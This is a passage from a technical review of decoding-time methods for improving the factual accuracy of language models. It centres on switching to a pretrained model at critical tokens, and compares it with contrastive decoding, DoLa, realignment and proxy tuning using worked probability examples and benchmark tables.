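| 4 | Scarfe (0.70) | Yes | Scarfe (0.95) | Scarfe |
| 5 | full stop (0.65) | No | – | full stop |
| 6 | stop token (0.90) | – | – | the answer ends |

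The third step determines the answer. At the fourth step, both models predict "Scarfe" because it is likely to follow "Gerald", so the classifier's call to the pretrained model doesn't change the result.

### How a switch can go wrong

The answer can go wrong before the first critical token. Suppose the aligned model had written "She married the singer" and the classifier had not marked "singer" as critical. Her husband, Gerald Scarfe, is a cartoonist. The pretrained model would then have to continue a sentence about a singer, so its probability for "Gerald" might fall from 0.50 to 0.05 while "Paul" rises to 0.80. Greedy decoding would choose "Paul", even though the pretrained model can produce the right name when the preceding text is correct.

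A missed token has a similar effect. If the classifier answers "No" to "Paul" in the third step, the wrong first name stays. Even if the classifier then flags the surname, the pretrained model will probably continue "Paul" with "McCartney".

The pretrained model can also be wrong when the aligned model is right. Suppose the aligned model gives the correct name, "Gerald", a probability of 0.90, while the pretrained model ranks "Paul" first at only 0.40. The classifier outputs "Yes" because the token is a name, and the program replaces "Gerald" with "Paul". The algorithm doesn't compare the two models' probabilities. It relies on the pretrained model being right more often when the two disagree, and whether that holds varies between model families. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method will need a careful redesign to be useful if newer tuning methods make the aligned model at least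 as factual as the pretrained one.

Switching between models can itself cause errors. If the classifier outputs "No" halfway through a surname, the answer can contain the first part of one name and the last part of another. The pretrained model can also end the answer early, because its stop token is accepted at any critical position. The system that Wang and colleagues published in 2026 avoids the first problem by switching only between words, and the second by letting only the aligned model end the text. The aligned model also always writes the first token, so the answer at least begins as a reply to the user.

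An answer such as "I don't have that information" contains no name or number, so the classifier may never call the pretrained model, even if that model could supply the fact.

### What the method costs

Jin and colleagues estimate the cost for three models of 13 billion parameters each. Let n be the number of tokens in the answer and k the cost of generating one. The aligned model proposes every token, which costs nk, as in ordinary generation. The classifier judges every token, which costs another nk. If a tenth of the tokens are critical, the pretrained model adds 0.1nk, plus a cost t for reading its context. The total is

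nk + nk + 0.1nk + t = 2.1nk + t.

A 200-token answer would need 200 steps of the aligned model, 200 of the classifier and 20 of the pretrained model, so the classifier accounts for most of the extra computation.

Real timings could differ from this estimate. The pretrained model also has to process every token the aligned model has generated since the last switch. It can process them together in little more time than it takes to generate one, so 2.1 is a plausible measure of waiting time. The number of calculations is higher, because processing a token takes about as much computation as generating one. If t covers only the prompt, the total is closer to 3nk. The three models also have to be in memory together. At two bytes per parameter, their 39 billion parameters take up 78 gigabytes, compared with 26 for the aligned model alone.

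The method needs relatively less extra compute when the writing models are larger than the classifier. If compute per token rises in proportion to the number of parameters, two 70-billion-parameter models with the same 13-billion-parameter classifier need about 1.3 times the compute of ordinary generation, plus t. Jin and colleagues point out that this is less than contrastive decoding needs, since contrastive decoding runs two models at every token to compare their probabilities. With 13-billion-parameter writing models, the large classifier makes their method use slightly more compute than contrastive decoding.

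A small aligned model can also call a large pretrained one. If the aligned model has 7 billion parameters and the pretrained one has 70 billion, the same calculation gives about 40% of the compute needed to generate everything with a 70-billion-parameter model. All 90 billion parameters, including the classifier's, still have to be in memory.

The classifier could probably be much smaller. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained detectors to mark the wrong tokens in solutions to maths problems. On one benchmark, training raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's F1 from 10% to 64%, compared with 55% for a 32-billion-parameter general reasoning model. A trained 8-billion-parameter detector reached 65%, so size made little difference among the trained detectors. They marked finished solutions, whereas the classifier has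 to judge an answer as it is generated, but finding names and numbers should be easier than finding mathematical errors. A 0.6-billion-parameter classifier would reduce the estimate for the 13-billion-parameter models from 2.1 to about 1.15 times ordinary generation.

### Finding risky tokens with one generating model

Several newer methods also try to intervene only at tokens that matter for factual accuracy, but a single model writes the whole answer. They find these tokens using the model's probabilities or internal signals, so they don't need a critical-token classifier.

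Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, have a larger model check the one that writes. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the checking model is Llama 2 70B Chat. The small model writes three tokens at a time, and the program calculates a score for them:

r = Σ wₛ × P_reference(token s) ÷ P_writer(token s),

where the weights wₛ become slightly smaller as the answer grows, so that early tokens count more. The ratio is near 1 when the models agree. If the small model gives "Paul" a probability of 0.9 and the large one gives it 0.1, the ratio is 0.11. The three tokens pass if their weighted average ratio is above a threshold.

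Such an average can stay fairly high even when one of the tokens is a wrong name among ordinary words. For example, if the ratios are 1, 1 and 0.11 and the weights are nearly equal, the average is about 0.70. A threshold of 0.5 would accept all three tokens, and a threshold of 0.8 would reject them.

After a rejection, the program tries the small model's two most probable tokens at the first of the three positions. It extends each with two options for the second position, keeps the two highest-scoring sequences, and repeats this for the third. The best sequence replaces the original. Unlike the critical-token method, this procedure can revise a word or two before the suspicious one.

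All the candidates come from the small model, however, so a correct name that it ranks third or lower can't enter the answer at that point. Switching to another model avoids this limit, so it can help more when the correct answer has almost disappeared from the aligned model's samples, as it often had in the tuned Gemma 3 models.

Chang and colleagues report that the program regenerated between 10% and 39% of tokens, depending on the model and the test. On a sample of TriviaQA, the score of Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 64.8% to 72.1%, though this gain relies on a model ten times larger. Generation took 5.7 times as long per token as greedy decoding, but the reported throughput implies a slowdown of about 2.7 times, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. By either measure, this method is slower than the estimate for the critical-token method.

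Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, do without a second language model. Earlier research had traced much of a model's factual recall to the feed-forward blocks in its middle layers, which process each token's internal state separately. Ryu and colleagues switched off these blocks in seven neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the probability of a correct TriviaQA answer fell. In Llama 3.1 8B the effect was largest for layers 12 to 18, and they used that span to define a signal for any candidate token v:

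δ(v) = log P(v) − log P_off(v),

where P_off is the probability with the blocks switched off. The signal was high for names, numbers and answers, and close to zero for words such as "the" and "of". It thus picks out roughly the tokens that Jin and colleagues call critical. In answers with factual errors, unusually high values were also more common at the false tokens than at the others.

Computing the signal directly would mean running the model twice at every step. Ryu and colleagues therefore trained a small network to estimate it from the model's internal state. This required no labels for truth, since the training targets came from switching the layers off. The program searches through several possible continuations and scores each candidate token as

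log P(v) − 0.5 × max(0, δ(v) − 3) + bonus,

where the bonus is 0.3 if the estimated signal is at least 0.5 and below 3, and zero otherwise. Take two candidates with invented values. The first has a probability of 0.5 and a signal of 5, which gives −0.69 − 1.00 = −1.69. The second has a probability of 0.3 and a signal of 2, which gives −1.20 + 0.30 = −0.90. The second wins although the model considered it less likely. In one real case, the question was which country in northern Europe had had the best scores in the PISA school tests since 2015. Llama 3.1 answered Finland with greedy decoding and Estonia, the correct answer, with the adjusted scores.

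The method took only 1.10 times as long per token as greedy decoding. It raised the FActScore of Llama 3.1 from 47% to 67%, but two other models gained less than one percentage point. A high signal is weak evidence of an error, because true facts depend on the same layers. Even so, when a correct token already ranked first, the scoring kept it there at least 97.9% of the time on the two question-answering tests. Ryu and colleagues note that the method does not distinguish facts the model never learned from facts it fails to recall.

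Obeso and colleagues also read the writing model's internal state, but their detector estimates directly whether a name or date is fabricated. The simplest version is a single weighted sum, computed while the model writes with almost no extra computation. With Llama 3.3 70B, it caught 65% of the fabricated items in long answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the genuine ones. A version with additional trained weights caught 72%. A detector based on the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, caught only 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

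When the detector was used to stop an answer and return "I don't know" instead, a meaningful reduction in false answers meant losing about half of the correct ones. In principle, the detector could instead trigger a switch to the pretrained model, which would preserve more of the aligned model's correct names than a classifier that flags every name. *Token-Guard* (2026) instead discards candidate tokens with low scores in the model's internal representation, then scores longer fragments for their risk of hallucination.

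## What the critical-token experiments found

Jin and colleagues tested the critical-token method on 7,993 questions from TriviaQA, 3,610 from Natural Questions, and the 500 names in FActScore, where a model has to write a biography for each name. They used Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, all models from 2023, and used no benchmark data for training or tuning. The aligned models answered in free text, with a temperature of 1 whenever they sampled. The pretrained models had a prompt with five examples.

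Jin and colleagues ran each experiment only once because repeating them all would have taken too much computation. To estimate how much chance affected the scores, they used bootstrapping, which recomputes a score on many random redraws of the results. For most of the sampled scores, the standard deviation was 0.4 points on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. If two equally good systems made independent errors, their scores would differ by more than 1.1 points on TriviaQA or 1.7 on Natural Questions about one time in twenty. Because the systems all answered the same questions, somewhat smaller gaps can also be meaningful.

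### Results on short questions

Each cell below gives the score on TriviaQA and then on Natural Questions, as the percentage of outputs that contain an accepted answer.

| Method | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, sampling | 82.5 / 46.4 | 73.6 / 38.9 | 66.7 / 35.3 | 76.8 / 41.9 |
| Aligned, greedy | 83.3 / 46.7 | 75.9 / 40.7 | 69.7 / 36.3 | 77.4 / 43.1 |
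| Aligned, greedy only at critical tokens | 84.0 / 46.3 | 76.3 / 40.8 | 66.8 / 33.9 | 77.6 / 44.4 |
| Both models, entropy router | 85.5 / 48.6 | 76.5 / 40.2 | 71.1 / 37.2 | 79.0 / 45.4 |
| Both models, equal mixing | 86.7 / 49.5 | 79.4 / 42.8 | 71.1 / 35.6 | 78.8 / 46.0 |
| Critical-token method | 88.0 / 51.9 | 79.9 / 44.0 | 72.4 / 36.5 | 80.1 / 47.3 |
| Pretrained, sampling | 84.5 / 40.6 | 73.4 / 31.2 | 63.9 / 25.5 | 74.5 / 33.4 |
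| Pretrained, greedy | 91.4 / 52.7 | 83.4 / 42.8 | 76.8 / 38.3 | 76.6 / 35.3 |

On TriviaQA with Llama 2 70B, the method raised the sampled aligned model's score from 82.5 to 88.0. The pretrained model on its own scored 91.4 with greedy decoding, so the method closed about 62% of the gap. For the two smaller Llama models, it closed 64% and 57%.

Little of the 70B model's gain came from removing randomness. Greedy decoding improved the aligned model by less than a point when used for every token, and by 1.5 points when used only at critical tokens. The other 4.0 points appeared only when the pretrained model supplied tokens. Jin and colleagues don't make clear how the greedy-only variant finds critical tokens, since they mention both the router and an entropy threshold. If it used the threshold, 1.5 of the 4.0 points came from changing models and 2.5 from the classifier's better choice of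 tokens.

Randomness in decoding mattered more in the smallest model. On TriviaQA, the full method raised Llama 2 7B Chat's score by 5.7 points, while greedy decoding alone raised it by 3.0. Across the four model pairs, the full method beat greedy decoding by 2.7 to 4.7 points on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, it beat greedy decoding by 3.3 to 5.2 points for three pairs, but by only 0.2 for Llama 2 7B.

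The pretrained models depended on greedy decoding far more than the aligned ones. Sampling lowered the pretrained Llama models' scores by 7 to 13 points on each benchmark, and with sampling, the pretrained model scored below the aligned model in seven of eight comparisons. Changing the model without also changing the decoding method would therefore probably have helped much less.

Jin and colleagues give two examples of recovered facts: the name of Jane Asher's husband, Gerald Scarfe, and the Canadian release date of *A Wrinkle in Time*. For the release date, the aligned Mistral model gave 23 March 2018 with both decoding methods, while the combined system gave 9 March. Jin and colleagues report seeing such recoveries frequently but give no count.

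### Entropy and equal mixing

The entropy router needs no trained classifier. It calls the pretrained model when the aligned model is uncertain about the next token, measured as

H = −Σ P(v) × log P(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Jin and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 for Llama 2 and 1.3 for Mistral, which selected about a tenth of the tokens.

Uncertainty is an imperfect sign that the next token affects factual accuracy. If the aligned model wrongly favors "Paul" with a probability of 0.9 over "Gerald" with 0.1, the entropy is only 0.33, so the entropy router leaves the error in place. Four equally likely continuations have an entropy of 1.39, so the router calls the pretrained model even if they differ only in style. The classifier scored 1.0 to 3.4 points higher than the entropy router on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions it scored 1.9 to 3.8 points higher,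 except with Llama 2 7B, where the entropy router scored 0.7 points higher.

The entropy router still gained 3.0 of the 5.5 points on TriviaQA with Llama 2 70B. Removing the classifier would lower Jin and colleagues' compute estimate for equally large models from 2.1 to 1.1 times that of ordinary generation, plus the compute needed to read the prompt. A developer with limited compute might accept the lower score.

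Equal mixing keeps the classifier, but at critical tokens it averages the two models' probabilities and takes the most probable token. It scored 0.5 to 2.5 points below the full switch in all eight comparisons. When the models disagree, averaging can still select the aligned model's token if that model is more confident. The lower scores therefore suggest that, in these model pairs, the pretrained model was more often right when the two disagreed about a critical token.

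### Other methods for improving factuality

Jin and colleagues also compared their method with four others that change a model's predictions or internal states during generation. One is contrastive decoding, which lowers the scores of tokens that a weaker model also favours. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) does this within a single model by subtracting an early layer's log probabilities from those of the last layer. It relies on the observation that facts tend to emerge in later layers. For instance, when the model predicts the capital of Washington State, the probability of "Seattle" stays similar across layers, while that of "Olympia" rises towards the end.

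*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) shifts the outputs of selected attention heads in directions associated with true answers. The directions come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents induced contrastive decoding, which trains a copy of the model on false statements and then penalizes tokens to which the copy assigns high probability. *DHI* (2026) builds on this method but trains the copy on ordinary factual data under a modified objective.

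These methods normally decode greedily, but Jin and colleagues also ran them with sampling on Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Method | TriviaQA, greedy | TriviaQA, sampling | Natural Questions, greedy | Natural Questions, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model alone | 69.7 | 66.7 | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Contrastive decoding | 68.3 | 64.2 | 37.0 | 34.2 |
| Inference-time intervention | 48.8 | 38.5 | 22.7 | 14.6 |
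| DoLa | 70.1 | 68.6 | 37.3 | 36.6 |
| Induced contrastive decoding | 69.1 | 64.2 | 37.4 | 34.7 |
| Critical-token method | – | 72.4 | – | 36.5 |

On TriviaQA, the critical-token method beat the best of these rivals by 2.2 to 2.6 points with Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral. On Natural Questions, it led by 1.3 points with Llama 2 13B and 1.8 with Mistral, but with Llama 2 7B it scored less than a point below contrastive decoding, DoLa, induced contrastive decoding and the entropy router. Those small differences could be due to chance, but they don't support Jin and colleagues' claim of the strongest performance across all model sizes and families. Jin and colleagues ran none of the four published rivals on Llama 2 70B because they lacked suitable models or computing power, so the method's large gains with that model can't be compared with theirs.

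Inference-time intervention did very badly. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model tended to describe something mentioned in the question without answering it. Li and colleagues had reported that their intervention raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, another instruction-tuned model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, but that increasing truthfulness could reduce helpfulness. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, which is a different task from recalling a name.

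The same difference may explain why Jin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues appear to disagree. Jin and colleagues treat the pretrained Llama 2 7B as the better source of facts. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used it as the weak model, whose predictions they subtract. This raised the share of TruthfulQA questions on which Llama 2 7B Chat ranked the best answer first from 37.6% to 41.8%. A pretrained model may repeat popular errors from its training text and still recall more names than its aligned version.

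Jin and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it needs no data from the same domain as the tests. However, they trained their classifier on factual questions about Wikipedia articles, and these questions resemble those in both test sets.

### Biographies

FActScore measures false statements more directly than the two question sets because it checks every statement in a biography. On FActScore, Jin and colleagues ran their own method only with Llama 2 7B and took the scores for the competing published methods from Zhang and colleagues. Jin and colleagues omit the last row, which comes from Zhang and colleagues.

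| System | Names answered | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, sampling | 42.2% | 58.0% |
| Aligned, greedy | 37.5% | 63.8% |
| Inference-time intervention | 41.9% | 62.4% |
| DoLa | 40.7% | 61.3% |
| Induced contrastive decoding | 36.1% | 66.3% |
| Critical-token method | 38.2% | 63.9% |
| Pretrained, greedy | 100% | 23.6% |

On biographies, the critical-token method scored 5.9 points higher than the aligned model with sampling, but about the same as the aligned model with greedy decoding. Its gain could therefore come entirely from removing randomness. Jin and colleagues point out that their method keeps the variety of sampling, which is an advantage over greedy decoding. Induced contrastive decoding scored 2.5 points higher than greedy decoding, but it used a weak model trained on 3,500 false biographies.

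The pretrained model's score of 23.6% isn't directly comparable, because that model also wrote about the obscure people whom the aligned model declined to describe. A simple bound allows for this. Suppose every statement the pretrained model made about those people was false. Its average on the 37.5% of names that the aligned model answered would then be

23.6 ÷ 0.375 = 62.9%,

and if any of those other statements were true, it would be lower. The aligned model scored 63.8% on the same names. With greedy decoding, the pretrained Llama 2 7B was therefore no more accurate than its aligned version, even on the names that the aligned model chose to answer.

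This result helps explain why the method gained nothing over greedy decoding, although the pretrained model might still supply better tokens when the aligned model generates the rest of the sentence. A larger Llama model might do better, since the method's advantage over greedy decoding on short questions was greater at 70B.

Min and colleagues found that statements late in a biography were less accurate than early ones in all three systems they examined. Later statements tend to be about less widely known facts, and early mistakes can lead to others. Min and colleagues warn that testing only short answers may not be enough to assess factual accuracy. Jin and colleagues have strong results on short questions, but their one test on longer text shows no clear benefit from the second model.

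### Different pairs of models

With Mistral, the pretrained model on its own was no better than the aligned one on TriviaQA and 7.8 points worse on Natural Questions. The two together beat both, scoring 80.1 on TriviaQA and 47.3 on Natural Questions. Jin and colleagues think the five examples in the prompt, which they designed with Llama 2 70B, were a poor fit for the pretrained Mistral. In the combined system, the aligned model's partial answer shows the pretrained model what kind of text to continue.

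A further test supports this explanation. When Jin and colleagues increased the number of examples in the pretrained model's prompt from zero to five, the combined system's score on Natural Questions improved only slightly. A partial answer can thus provide much of the benefit of a few-shot prompt. A pretrained model's score on a question set can therefore understate how many facts it would supply when continuing another model's partial answer.

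The pair may also succeed because each model can supply facts that the other cannot, or because the aligned model writes longer answers, which tend to score higher on answer recall. Jin and colleagues do not report answer lengths. With Llama 2 13B, their method scored 44.0 on Natural Questions, against 42.8 for the greedy pretrained model, although they call that model the ceiling for their method and write that the Llama results support this. The gap is small enough to be chance, but two models with different strengths could well outperform either one alone.

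Jin and colleagues expected a classifier trained on Llama 2 answers to work for another model family with similar tokens, and the gains with Mistral also support this.

Jin and colleagues then paired a small aligned model with a larger pretrained one. Llama 2 7B Chat with the pretrained 70B model scored 80.4 on TriviaQA and 43.8 on Natural Questions, compared with 72.4 and 36.5 when both models had 7 billion parameters. With a 13-billion-parameter aligned model instead, the scores rose to 84.9 and 47.8, which are 1.6 and 1.0 points higher than Llama 2 70B Chat scored alone with greedy decoding.

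Factual accuracy still depends heavily on the aligned model. With the same pretrained 70B model as the source of facts, TriviaQA scores rose from 80.4 to 84.9 to 88.0 as the aligned model grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. A smaller aligned model may misunderstand more questions, or begin more sentences in ways that lead the pretrained model to the wrong fact.

Pairing Llama 2 7B Chat with the pretrained Mistral 7B gave scores of 71.5 on TriviaQA and 37.7 on Natural Questions, about the same as the all-Llama pair and far below the all-Mistral pair. Jin and colleagues attribute this to differences in style and in how the two model families split text into tokens. The weaker aligned model is another likely cause, given how much the aligned model's size mattered in the other pairs.

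### Instruction-following

Jin and colleagues expected the method to do little damage to instruction-following, because the aligned model still writes about 90% of the tokens. They did not run an instruction-following benchmark. Their closest test measured the diversity of 100 sampled biographies of the first 15 people in the FActScore set, all with Llama 2 7B. They used self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences each text shares with the others. The overlap was almost identical to that of the aligned model sampling at a temperature of 1, so the greedy tokens did not make the texts noticeably more alike. The test did not measure whether an answer has the requested format, length or tone.

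Such tests were feasible. Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge DoLa's answers to open-ended questions and reported that it rated them higher than answers from ordinary decoding. Zhang and colleagues ran AlpacaEval 2.0, where induced contrastive decoding raised Llama 2 7B Chat's score from 4.9% to 5.2%.

Replacing even a small share of tokens can make an answer violate an instruction, because many instructions concern the names, dates and numbers that the classifier flags. The pretrained model may not receive the instruction, because the system prompt is part of the aligned model's prefix. Suppose a system prompt asks for all heights in feet, and the user asks about Everest. The aligned model proposes the start of "29,032", the classifier flags it as a number, and the pretrained model writes "8,849", the height in metres. The answer then violates the instruction if the aligned model continues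 with "metres", and is false if it continues with "feet".

Switching at critical tokens could also make a model less likely to use facts that a user supplies in the prompt. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested several other methods for this effect, but not critical-token switching. The prompts contained deliberately false facts, for example that Stan Lee created the television programme *WWE Velocity*, and questions whose intended answers depended on accepting those facts. With ten worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B Chat gave the intended answer 81% of the time. With DoLa, inference-time intervention or induced contrastive decoding, it did so only 65% to 68% of the time. Bi and colleagues attribute the drop to greater reliance on what the model learned in training.

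The critical-token method also makes an answer depend more on stored facts, so it needs the same test, with the supplied facts in both models' prompts. A general benchmark might not reveal the problem, because induced contrastive decoding slightly improved the AlpacaEval score of the same Llama model.

### Refusals and wrong answers

The original system prompt for Llama 2 made the models refuse most of the questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Jin and colleagues replaced it with a two-sentence request for a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. This makes it fairer to compare recall, because a refusal is little evidence of what a model can recall, but the scores are for models with much of their usual caution removed. For the biographies, they used a longer prompt with safety instructions, and the aligned model declined to write about most of the people named.

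Answer recall scores both a refusal and a wrong answer as zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of marking rewards guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and "I don't know" never earns a point. Wrong answers could therefore have increased even as the TriviaQA score rose from 82.5 to 88.0. If the sampled aligned model had refused 10% of the questions and answered 7.5% wrongly, and the combined system never refused, wrong answers would have risen to 12%. Jin and colleagues report refusal rates only for biographies, so their results on the two question sets show better recall but not whether hallucination decreased.

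The scores also leave out any other claims in an answer, such as the combined system's statement that the novel *A Wrinkle in Time* first came out in Canada in 1963.

Some evidence suggests that token replacement leaves most refusals unchanged. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model had written anything, Nguyen and colleagues compared its score for the most likely refusal-opening token with its score for the most likely other token. In 97.6% of cases, the higher score correctly predicted whether the model would refuse. A refusal usually opens with a word such as "I" or "Unfortunately", which the critical-token classifier should not flag, so the rest of the refusal should normally follow.

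The biography results fit this account. The combined system answered 38.2% of the names, slightly fewer than the sampled aligned model. The pretrained model alone answers every time, so the combined system should have answered more names than the aligned model if replacing tokens often turned refusals into answers.

A refusal can still be overwritten if the classifier wrongly flags a word as part of a fact. For example, the aligned model may write "His date of birth is" and propose "unknown" as the next word. If the classifier flags "unknown", the pretrained model will probably write a date instead, even if it gives that date a low probability. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

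Aligned models also often answer when they should decline. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, they leaned towards an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Once the aligned model has started such an answer, the pretrained model supplies the name or date, which it may not have learned either. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on such errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result applies to a model whose probabilities match its training data, and greedy decoding can remove only the errors caused by random sampling.

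Such replacements could do more harm in assistants trained to admit ignorance than they did in Llama 2 with its shortened prompt. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. To test the critical-token method on such an assistant, researchers would have to count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, before and after adding the pretrained model.

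## Combining the two models' probabilities instead of switching

Combining both models' probabilities for every token removes the need for a router to identify the factual tokens. A program can average the probabilities or favour tokens to which one model assigns a higher probability than the other does. With a third model, it can also transfer the effect of tuning from a small model to a large one. These methods require running the models at nearly every step. When the models favour different names, the result can also be very different from that of switching, which uses only one model's probabilities for each token.

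### Averaging

The simplest combination is a weighted average, in which the pretrained model's probabilities have weight w and the aligned model's have weight 1 − w. A switch allows only w = 0 or w = 1, while an average can use any value in between. Suppose the answer so far is "In 1981 Jane Asher married", and the models consider three first names, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Aligned model | Pretrained model | Average, w = 0.5 |
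|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gerald | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| John | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

With greedy decoding, averaging the two models' probabilities still produces "Paul", the aligned model's wrong answer, while switching to the pretrained model produces "Gerald". The aligned model's probability for "Paul" is 0.70 higher than for "Gerald", while the pretrained model's probability for "Gerald" is only 0.20 higher than for "Paul". A weighted average would therefore produce "Gerald" only if the pretrained model's weight were above 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about 78%.

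The same arithmetic preserves a correct answer when the aligned model is confident in it and the pretrained model is unsure. But in Jin and colleagues' tests, mixing the probabilities equally at critical tokens always scored lower than a full switch.

A program can also average logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, calculate the combined logit of a token v as

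s(v) = λ × s_aligned(v) + (1 − λ) × s_reference(v).

Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and rescaling them. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives "Paul" a probability of 57% and "Gerald" 26%, so the wrong name is still the most likely.

The formula follows from the usual goal of preference training, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model. A penalty with strength β limits the movement. The ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

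P_reference(answer) × exp(reward ÷ β).

Changing λ has the same effect as retraining with a penalty of β ÷ λ, exactly for whole answers and approximately for single tokens. A developer can therefore try weaker or stronger alignment without retraining. The reference model in these experiments had gone through instruction tuning but not preference training, though a pretrained model can be used instead.

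Liu and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 it gave instructions, and at λ = 1 it advised against doing so. At λ = 10 it still warned the user, but its text started to become incoherent. Any λ above 1 gives the reference model a negative weight, which turns averaging into a form of contrastive decoding.

### Contrastive decoding

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compare a large pretrained model, the expert, with a small one, the amateur. They score each token by

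score(v) = log P_expert(v) − log P_amateur(v).

Small models produce repetitive or off-topic text more often than large ones, so a token is less likely to be such a mistake if the large expert model gives it a much higher probability than the small amateur model does. Li and colleagues paired a 13-billion-parameter expert with a 125-million-parameter amateur.

Choosing tokens by the difference alone can produce nonsense. The expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of only 3 in a billion, but the amateur gave it far less, so it scored higher than any sensible continuation. The program therefore considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the expert's most likely token. This limit also helps when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both models gave the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference was almost zero, but the program still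 chose it because no other token passed the limit. Human raters judging coherence preferred the resulting texts 2.6 times as often as texts from a common form of sampling.

An amateur model of 125 million parameters stores few facts, so subtracting its log-probabilities removes little knowledge. But if the expert is an aligned model and the amateur is the pretrained model it came from, contrastive decoding subtracts the predictions of the model that the critical-token method relies on for facts. In the Jane Asher example, the scores are 0.98 for "Paul", −0.69 for "John" and −1.61 for "Gerald". The correct name, "Gerald", comes last because the pretrained model favours it.

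This arrangement can even reject a correct answer that both models rank first. Suppose the aligned model gives "Gerald" 0.50 and "Paul" 0.40, while the pretrained model gives them 0.70 and 0.10. The ratio is 0.71 for "Gerald" and 4 for "Paul", so "Paul" is chosen. The limit on improbable tokens doesn't exclude "Paul", since 0.40 is far more than a tenth of 0.50.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless improved a chat model's score this way on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions rather than obscure names and dates. *Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators* (2024) replaces the pretrained amateur with two models, one tuned toward hallucination and one toward truthfulness.

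### Adding a small model's tuning to a large pretrained model

Two groups working at about the same time arrived at a formula with three models. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call it emulated fine-tuning, and Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call it proxy tuning:

s(v) = s_large pretrained(v) + s_small tuned(v) − s_small pretrained(v).

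The last two terms together measure how tuning changed the small model's score for each token. Adding that change to the large pretrained model's score approximates tuning the large model the same way. In terms of probabilities, the program multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small pretrained model's, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

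Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The pretrained models are inclined to give his year of birth. The small tuned model understands that the user wants a place but doesn't know which. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Large pretrained | Small tuned | Small pretrained | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
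| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Paris | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Beijing | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The combination ranks "Paris" first, although none of the three models does so alone. The ratio of the small models' probabilities rules out the year, and the large model's probabilities determine which city ranks highest.

The terms can also be regrouped as the small tuned model plus the difference between the large and small pretrained models. This makes the method contrastive decoding between two pretrained models, with the result added to a tuned one. It subtracts a pretrained model too, but it adds a larger one that stores more knowledge.

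If the two pretrained models are the same, their probabilities cancel out and the formula gives the tuned model's probabilities. Applying it to a pretrained model and its own aligned version therefore recovers nothing that was lost in alignment. Any gain in factual accuracy has to come from a larger or better pretrained model.

The change in the small model can also include lost facts. If tuning lowered the small model's probability for "Gerald" from 0.50 to 0.10, the formula cuts the large model's probability to a fifth before rescaling. Liu and colleagues trained a small model further on recent news articles and applied the change to GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about recent news rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, which shows that new facts can transfer this way. Presumably, the loss of a fact can transfer too.

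### Pretraining scale and tuning scale

Mitchell and colleagues used emulated fine-tuning to vary the size of the pretrained model and the scale of the tuning separately. In each of three model families from 2023 (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon), they compared the small tuned model, the large tuned model, a large pretrained model with small-scale tuning, and a small pretrained model with large-scale tuning. The Llama 2 models had 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

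Each system answered 256 everyday requests from a dialogue dataset and 256 questions from a Reddit forum that asks for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated how likely a very critical user was to be completely satisfied. Mitchell and colleagues then placed each result on a scale from 0, the small tuned model, to 1, the large tuned model:

(score − small tuned score) ÷ (large tuned score − small tuned score).

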